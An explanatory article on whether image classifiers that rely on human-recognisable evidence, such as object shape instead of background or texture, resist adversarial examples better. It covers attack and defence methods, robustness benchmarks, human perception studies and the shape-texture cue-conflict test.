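# Whether image classifiers that rely on human-meaningful evidence are harder to fool

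## What it means for a prediction to rest on meaningful visual evidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "lion", "race car" or "cow". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They do as well as people or better on standard tests with ordinary photographs, but they are easy to fool. More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the problem persists despite ten years of work on defences.

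A long-standing suspicion is that networks are easy to fool because of the patterns they rely on. A network can name the right class by using patterns that a person would recognise as belonging to that class, or patterns that merely tend to occur alongside the label. If relying on merely correlated patterns makes networks fragile, then networks that rely on recognisable ones should be harder to fool. Whether they are is an empirical question, and answering it requires some definitions.

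### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a list of numbers. Most classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, accept images of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. CIFAR-10, the other common test set, has ten classes and tiny images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score z for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

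p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here x is the image, c is a class, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to one, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, usually −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y is its correct label. This loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, not on which pixels produced that probability, so any pattern that predicts the label in the training photographs can lower it.

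### The cow and the grass

Most photographs of cows also contain grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of how well animal recognition carries over to new places, includes examples of algorithms that correctly classify cows on an Alpine pasture but miss or misclassify cows on a beach. The algorithms seem to have relied partly on the pasture to recognize the cows.

Two imaginary classifiers both label a photograph of a cow in a field "cow", but one responds to the animal's body and the other to the grass. They are equally good if judged only by whether the label is right.

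Here, visual evidence means the parts or properties of an image that change the model's output when someone changes them. Suppose one classifier identifies cows by the grass around them and another by the cow's body. If someone paints the cow out of a field, the grass classifier still labels the image "cow", but it fails if someone moves the cow to a beach. The body classifier stops predicting "cow" when the cow is removed and still recognizes it on the beach, which shows that its evidence lies in the object. Researchers run versions of this test by swapping backgrounds.

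Evidence inside the object's outline may still not be evidence that a person would recognise. A classifier could respond to a pattern in the pixels of the cow's coat that is too faint for anyone to see but happens to go with the label. Researchers call such a pattern a non-robust feature if a small perturbation can reverse it. A stricter test is whether the prediction would change when, and only when, a person's judgement would. A classifier can fail this test by being too sensitive, so that an invisible change to the coat flips the answer from "cow" to "dog". It can also fail by being too insensitive, so that the answer stays "cow" after someone replaces the cow with a horse, because the field has not changed. Adversarial attacks are used to test for excess sensitivity and mostly don't test for insensitivity.

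The semantic alignment of a prediction is the match between the image patterns that drive it and the patterns people recognise as marking that class. Alignment is a matter of degree, and it is primarily a property of a single prediction, since a network may respond to a cow's body in one photograph and to the field in the next. "An aligned model" is therefore shorthand for a model whose predictions are mostly aligned. The definition allows some use of context, because people also rely on the field when the cow is a distant brown smudge. But nobody thinks grass is part of what makes something a cow, and a classifier that labels an empty field "cow" makes a mistake that people do not make.

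### Accuracy, brain recordings and plausible explanations

High accuracy does not establish semantic alignment. The two cow classifiers, for example, would get identical scores on a test set where every cow stands on grass.

Reliance on meaningful evidence can also be confused, less obviously, with similarity between a model's internal representations and brain recordings. Neuroscientists measure this similarity by showing the same pictures to a network and a primate, then computing how well the network's internal activations correspond to activity in the animal's visual cortex. But a network may encode a great deal that its final classification step ignores. Its middle layers could represent the cow's body much as a monkey's cortex does while its last layer relies on the grass. The measured connection to robustness is also weak. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel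 (2025) attacked 118 vision models that had scores from Brain-Score, a library of such comparisons. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models. Average similarity to human behaviour explained less, and was statistically significant only under the weakest attack, where it explained 7.1%. Even the strongest attack allowed only a quarter of the change that is usual for ImageNet, so these results are weak evidence about larger perturbations.

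Many tools explain a prediction with a heat map that colours each region of the image by its estimated influence. A map that highlights the cow and leaves the field dark does not establish that the classifier relies on meaningful evidence. The influence is only estimated, so changing the highlighted pixels may not have the effect that the colours suggest. Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is, and the cow's outline occupies the same region as any pattern in its coat that people can't see. The better check is to change the supposed evidence and record what happens to the output, which is why the definition of visual evidence above is based on change rather than appearance.

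### Three kinds of robustness

"Robust" also has several meanings. Adversarial robustness is resistance to an opponent who searches for a change to an image that will make the model misclassify it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The change is usually imperceptible, and people still classify the image correctly. Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or compression, with no opponent involved, such as the cow in fog or in a badly compressed JPEG. Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on kinds of images that were rare or absent in training, such as the cow on the beach or a pencil drawing of a cow.

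A model can gain in one of these respects and lose in another, so a result about one kind of robustness can't be assumed to hold for another. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cow". Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a relative of it, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start. When an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 76.6% to zero, while ΔCLIP's falls from 74.8% to 60.0%. On unfamiliar images that nobody has attacked, ΔCLIP does better than CLIP on sketches (68.3% against 61.0%) but worse on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and settings (63.3% against 71.7%), and far worse on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong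 (46.1% against 77.5%). The two models also differ in size and training data, so training on attacked images may not be the cause of these gaps.

### Attacks, and why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Anyone who measures adversarial robustness has to fix what the attacker may do. This set of permitted changes is the threat model, and the most common kind limits the size of the change. Write δ for the numbers that the attacker adds to the image x, and y for the correct label. The attack succeeds if

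argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In words, the most probable class for the altered image is a wrong one, and the change is no bigger than ε. The size of the change is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the standard ImageNet limit of ε = 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most four. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is instead the square root of the summed squared changes, so a limit on it permits large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

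Attackers usually find δ by following the gradient. They compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, move every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pull back anything that has strayed past the limit, and repeat. The procedure is called projected gradient descent. It also underlies the main defence, adversarial training, in which developers attack each training image as they go and fit the network to the attacked version:

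minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the network with parameters θ and L is the loss. The inner maximisation plays the attacker, the outer minimisation the defender. It is expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training step with the customary ten-step attack at nine times the cost of an ordinary one.

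True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no successful δ exists. Nobody can check every δ in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Some of those images may have a successful δ that no attack found, so the measured figure is, as Salvatore and colleagues put it, an upper bound on the true value.

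Most researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that their figures are comparable. Two of the attacks follow gradients of different loss functions, one searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and one, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. The mixture matters because some defences do little more than disrupt the gradients, which stops gradient-following attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Hoak and colleagues had to discard seven models with a simulated early visual cortex because AutoAttack would not run on them, and they suspect that earlier reports overstated those models' robustness.

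Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based their public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on AutoAttack, but they also invite attacks designed against particular models because AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. MeanSparse, for example, adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features, and a CIFAR-10 model modified this way reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network, when evaluators replaced the added operation with an approximation in the gradient calculation.

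### Where the best models stand in 2026

That unmodified network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, holds the CIFAR-10 record at 73.71%. It still ranked first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the leaderboard positions of the models it tested. For ImageNet, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 62.12% as the leaderboard's best figure and notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. A higher result, which Bunzel does not list, comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), in which Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack. They named the approach AdvXL, and their code release (UCSC-VLAA, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*) gives the same model's accuracy on unattacked images.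 Researchers were still choosing AdvXL models as their large robust image encoders in mid-2026, for example in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

| Test set and ℓ∞ limit | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
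| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 83.9% | 71.0% | UCSC-VLAA |

Bunzel found that, without any attack, the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture.

The right ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, in what they describe as a small-scale study, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fit. One picture of a horse, for example, was no longer clearly a horse to the people who saw it. A classifier that still answered "horse" would be scored as robust,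 even though a person would change their answer. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee semantic alignment, even within the standard threat model.

### Three claims about the link

People who say that meaningful evidence makes classifiers robust may mean any of three things. The first is that, among existing models, the more aligned ones, which rely more on patterns people recognise, should be more robust. The second is the converse, that networks which resist attack have come to use the patterns people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) dispute a version of this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* and argue that researchers should evaluate the two properties separately. The third, which is the most useful to anyone who builds classifiers, is the causal claim that making a model more aligned makes it more robust.

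Ranking existing models cannot establish that relying on human-meaningful evidence makes a classifier harder to fool. Adversarial training, or a larger and more varied training set, might produce both properties without either causing the other. To test the causal claim, researchers need to train the same architecture on the same data, with and without a method that encourages it to use recognisable evidence, and then attack both versions equally hard.

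The claim that aligned models are more robust can also be circular. If "aligned" means that a prediction changes only when a person's judgement would, then every adversarial example is by definition a failure of alignment, and aligned models are trivially more robust. The claim is informative only if researchers measure alignment without using the attacks, for instance by testing whether a model that labels a cow responds to the animal's shape, its coat or the field around it.

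## Why meaningful evidence might make a classifier harder to fool

Shifting each pixel value by at most 4/255 can ruin an ordinary network's accuracy, yet a person looking at the altered picture of a cow still sees a cow. The features people use to recognise cows must therefore survive changes of that size, so a network that used only those features should withstand them too.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in the other direction, from robustness to human-meaningful evidence. Adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that people also ignore, so they expected robust networks to come closer to human vision. They saw a sign of this in the robust networks' input gradients, which look more like the object.

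The argument from human vision has gaps. People may be easier to fool than they seem, or their resistance may come from how the brain processes an image rather than from the features it uses. A network could also use human-meaningful features and still be easy to fool, or be hard to fool while relying on other features.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the word "feature" an exact meaning. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

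E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that the number tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes that the threat model permits. To pass the second test, a feature must still correlate with the correct class on average after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

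Neither definition mentions people, so a robust feature need not be one that a person would use to recognise a cat. Furriness is probably robust, because faint pixel changes do not hide a cat's fur, but a thick coloured border around every cat picture would also be robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the loss.

### Training on labels that look wrong

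To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test photographs, with their correct labels.

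If the perturbations were just noise that happened to fool the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. The perturbations must have contained patterns that actually match the new labels.

One possible objection is that the perturbations also add faint traces of visible features. The machine-learning researcher Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small amount of accuracy when the new labels are random. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a second version of the experiment, in which the original class determined the new label, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs "cat" and lose accuracy. The network trained on these labels still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a nine-class version of ImageNet,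 accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with labels determined by the original class.

They also tried the reverse, building images that contain mostly robust features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, was substantially resistant to attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. This comes close to a causal test, since only the available features changed. But a robust network chose those features rather than a person, so the experiment shows that robust features make classifiers robust, not that human-recognisable features do.

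Some adversarial examples do not seem to depend on features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) compared examples from a standard attack with examples that fool one network but do not transfer to another. After the random image alterations used in training, the standard examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the non-transferable ones went back to the correct label. The paper attributes much of the non-transferable examples' success to mechanisms other than manipulating data features, though it expects a spectrum rather than two distinct types. A network that used only meaningful features could still be vulnerable to such mechanisms.

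Researchers also disagree about how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues judged usefulness within a single way of training, and proposes measuring it across several. Salvatore and colleagues instead explain adversarial examples geometrically. They argue that the images a network confidently assigns to a class fill so much of image space that every image lies close to one of them.

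### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues described an artificial task in which the most accurate classifier is necessarily easy to fool. It is simple enough to work through with numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" consists of 901 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₉₀₁ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.1·y and variance 1

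The sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is weak on its own, since its sign is right only 54% of the time. But their average has mean 0.1·y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely heavily on the weak features.

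If an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.2, the means of the weak features can move from 0.1·y to −0.1·y. The mean of their average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and a classifier that uses this average drops to about 0.1% accuracy. The same attack can only reduce x₁ from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

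No classifier can combine x₁ with the weak features to get both the robustness of x₁ and the ordinary accuracy of the weak features. Suppose y is +1, x₁ is right, and the attacker has shifted the weak features. The result is statistically identical to an unattacked image with y = −1 and a wrong x₁, so a classifier has to treat the two alike. Unattacked images with a wrong x₁ make up 5% of ordinary data, while attacked images with a right x₁ make up 95% of attacked data. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% therefore lowers accuracy under attack by up to 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can't have robust accuracy above 19%.

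A similar pattern appeared in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, whereas an adversarially trained one ignored features whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated features also produced a robust classifier.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that photographs do not force the same trade-off. In the image collections it examined, pairs of pictures from different classes that lay close together were too rare to show up in the test sets, so high accuracy and high robustness should be possible at once. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

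The larger problem for the argument about human evidence is that nothing in the model makes x₁ meaningful. This feature resists attack because a shift of 0.2 is small next to a value of 1. It could stand for the outline of a cow, the green of the field, or a photographer's watermark. The weak features could be meaningful too, like the individual hairs of the cow's coat. The model supports the claim that strong signals are harder to reverse than weak ones. Extending that claim to human-meaningful evidence requires assuming that people rely on the strong signals and that the meaningless signals in the data are mostly weak.

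That second assumption can fail. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built a related model with two features. The feature that defines the class has size 1/2, and an irrelevant feature, which tracks the label only in cleaned-up training data, has size 1. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.99 can reverse the meaningful feature but not the irrelevant one. They suspect that MNIST contains a real example. The number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives large perturbations, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

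### How steady people are

Small perturbations usually don't fool people, but there are exceptions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) attacked ten networks at once, on the theory that a perturbation that fools many networks might also fool people. Each network had a layer in front of it that mimicked the blurring of the eye, and the attack allowed changes of up to 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

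People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Poorer image quality could explain that, so the researchers also added the same perturbations upside down, which caused fewer mistakes. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance, which poor image quality does not explain. With unlimited time, however, people generally recognised the true class.

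Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two versions of one photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked questions such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the class in the question 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. So people do register something in the perturbations, but it affects their answers only when they can't answer from the object itself.

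A separate dispute concerns stranger images, including patterns of television static that networks confidently label as objects. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could reliably anticipate which labels machines would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argued that the agreement was weak and probably came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The agreement fell to near chance when the choice of images and answers was controlled. People can also guess a machine's label without seeing the image as that object, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people's own judgments are steady.

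Attacks on robust networks have much larger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed photographs from nine animal classes within an ℓ2 limit of 30 and showed them for 200 milliseconds. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of size 30 does not disturb people's judgements, and attacks on an ordinary network mostly did not either. But perturbations from an adversarially trained network caused about 90% of people's answers to differ from the original class. The researchers could also steer people to a chosen class 60% of the time, where chance is about 11%. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

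This is evidence against the idea that people are steady in every direction, but it supports the argument fairly well. The limit was five times the size of a full 4/255 change, so people may well be steady within the usual threat model. The successful perturbations also added recognisable parts of the new animal to the picture, which gave people a reason to change their answer. The robust network was sensitive to changes that matter to people, although people needed roughly twice as large a change to be equally affected.

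Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, found a similar pattern using an independent classifier instead of human judges. They attacked six CLIP-type models and used the classifier to measure evidence for the target class in the attacked images. At a perturbation size of 4/255, there was almost none for any model. At 16/255 and 64/255, attacks on adversarially trained models added much more of this evidence than attacks on ordinary models.

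Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so all these studies have to test people with perturbations made for networks, which may not transfer to human vision. An attack designed directly against it might fool people more often. The robustness measured in people is therefore an upper bound on their true robustness, just as measured robust accuracy is for networks.

Even if people are as hard to fool as they appear, the features they use may not be the reason. Elsayed and colleagues note that a very brief glimpse leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack. Those connections may correct early mistakes when people have time to look, which could explain the results. If so, a network that used the same features in a single forward pass would get only part of the benefit. They also mention the possibility that people remain vulnerable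 even with unlimited time, but that attacks made on feedforward networks do not transfer to them.

### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A classifier can be hard to fool with small changes because it does not respond to things that matter. For example, it might still label an image "cow" after a horse has replaced the cow. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance.

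To find images that cause this failure, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into 1,000 class scores and a long list of leftover numbers that don't affect the classification, without losing any information. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the leftover numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as common ones of the time, and a gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in ResNet-152, a standard architecture.

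Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss. Once a network's scores predict the label, the loss does not push it to use the other evidence for the class in the image. The argument from human vision leaves unclear how much of the meaningful evidence a network must use. A network might recognise dogs by their ears alone, which are meaningful evidence, but an attacker would then only have to change the ears. People could still use the muzzle, legs and tail. To be as stable as people, a network would probably need to use most of the features they use.

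Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to attacks that exploit it. Tramèr and colleagues then measured the effect on MNIST. For each digit, they found a similar-looking training image of a different digit, aligned the two, and altered the original to look more like the other image, within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful only if people now labelled the image as a different digit.

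When the automated attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it changed the digit people saw in only 21 of 100 attempts. An undefended network gave the new digit in 33% of those cases, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did. The sample was small, but training against larger perturbations made networks steadily worse at recognizing the new digit.

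Their most striking result concerns a network whose developers had proved that at least 87% of its test answers would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, provided that the original label still counts as correct. On the 100 automated attacks at that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the answer will not change, which is the wrong behaviour when an edit has turned a 3 into a 5.

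The size of a pixel change is a poor measure of how much it alters the image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show that a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. No single limit on size can make a network respond to the pineapple and ignore all noise of that size. The researchers also prove that finding a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, but the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

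But MNIST makes the danger look greater than it is. A limit of 0.4 is about 25 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, and even the pineapple required a change about three times as large, in ℓ2 norm, as changing every pixel by 4/255. For photographs changed within the usual limits, excess sensitivity is still the more pressing problem.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Restricting a classifier to evidence that people recognise also has a drawback if the other evidence is informative. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment on five medical tasks, including CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue images, using perturbations of at most 4/255 and random new labels. To a specialist, the training images would have looked unaltered and the diagnoses wrong.

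Networks trained this way did much better than chance on all five tasks. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia it was 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. The patterns that ordinary networks pick up in medical images evidently carry diagnostic information, even though a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

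Mouton and colleagues then trained networks adversarially to discourage the use of those patterns, and tested the networks on clean and degraded images. The table shows the two tasks with the largest reported differences.

| Task | Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST | degraded | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
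| OctMNIST | degraded | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy, depending on the task, while the ordinary networks dropped to almost zero. The gain on degraded images appeared in every task except pneumonia, where even the network trained only on non-robust features performed well.

Some of the invisible patterns may be real signs of disease that are too faint for a doctor to notice, and others may be traces of a particular scanner or staining method. Both would help on test images from the same source, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The collapse on degraded images doesn't distinguish them either, since blur would erase a faint sign of disease as readily as a scanner artefact. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, too small to show much of what a specialist would look for, and the researchers did not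 test scans from other hospitals. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on where the classifier will be used. If the images will closely match the training set, discarding the fragile patterns mostly just lowers accuracy, but a clinic that expects its images to vary has good reason to discard them.

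## The cue-conflict test of shape against texture

To test whether semantic alignment makes classifiers more robust, researchers need to measure alignment without using attacks. Most have measured one part of it: whether a network classifies objects by shape or by texture. A cow's shape is the outline of its body and the contours within it, such as the edges of the legs and head. Its texture is the pattern of its coat, which looks much the same from one patch to the next. The usual test combines the shape of one class with the texture of another in one image and records which class the network names. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this test the de facto standard in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, though they want to replace it.

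### Why researchers chose shape

Children name things by shape. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Landau, Smith and Jones taught young children a made-up name for an unfamiliar object, and the children applied it to other objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture was different. Adults easily recognize objects in line drawings, which have no texture. If people mostly tell classes apart by shape, a network that uses shape is relying on evidence that people find meaningful.

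Many researchers assumed that networks already worked this way. The leading image classifiers were convolutional networks, which compute each value in a layer from a small neighbourhood of values in the layer below. According to the common account, the first layers pick out edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car.

Brendel and Bethge cast doubt on this account in 2019 with bag-of-local-features networks, or BagNets. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that processes an image in small patches and adds up the evidence for each class, ignoring the patches' positions. It cannot respond to an outline bigger than a patch. Yet *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet with patches only 9 pixels wide had the right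 ImageNet class among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time. The figure was 86.4% with 33-pixel patches and 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

A network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape, but ordinary networks might still use shape whenever it is available. To see which cue a network follows when it has both, researchers have to make the cues disagree. Baker and colleagues did this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) and found that people went by shape and networks by texture. The version of the test by Geirhos and colleagues became the standard.

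### Making the images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, including cats, elephants, bottles, ovens, and several kinds of vehicle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture is usually a patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures classified correctly by all four networks they planned to test.

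The researchers had also tried removing texture by turning the objects into black silhouettes or edge drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these pictures. But the networks had never seen anything like them in training, so either the unfamiliar style or the missing texture could explain the failures. A picture that combines shape and texture cues stays closer to an ordinary photograph.

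The technique for combining them is style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It relies on the internal responses of a trained network. Write F_i(p) for how strongly feature i responds at position p in some layer. The responses themselves, with their positions, represent the picture's content. To represent its style, the method multiplies the responses of each pair of features and sums over all positions:

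G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

The sum records which features occur together but not where. To put elephant skin on a cat, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content is close to that of the cat photograph and its G values are close to those of the skin. The result has the contours of a cat and the grey wrinkles of an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so they don't conflict. Scoring excludes those 80, which leaves 1,200 cue-conflict images.

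The method has known weaknesses. It defines shape and texture by a network's features rather than by human perception. It also spreads texture over the white background as well as the object, which *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) identifies as a confound.

### Scoring the answers

Ten people took the original test. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which the networks lack. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer.

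A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so the researchers map its answer to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. "Tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" both count as "cat". The researchers ignore classes outside the 16 categories, so if a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, its answer becomes "cat". Kim and colleagues found that when all 1,000 classes counted, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape class on an average of 4% of the images and the texture class on 21%. Restricting the answers to the 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

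The next step is to discard every answer that matches neither cue. Shape bias is the share of the remaining answers that match the shape:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Suppose a network classifies ten cue-conflict images. It names the shape class for two images, the texture class for six, and neither for the other two, such as answering "oven" for the cat with elephant skin. Shape bias excludes those last two answers, so the network scores 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. A score of 50% would mean that it followed the two cues equally often. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a model could get a high score by naming the shape class on a few images and neither class on the rest.

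### The first scores

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks were far below that:

| Network | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

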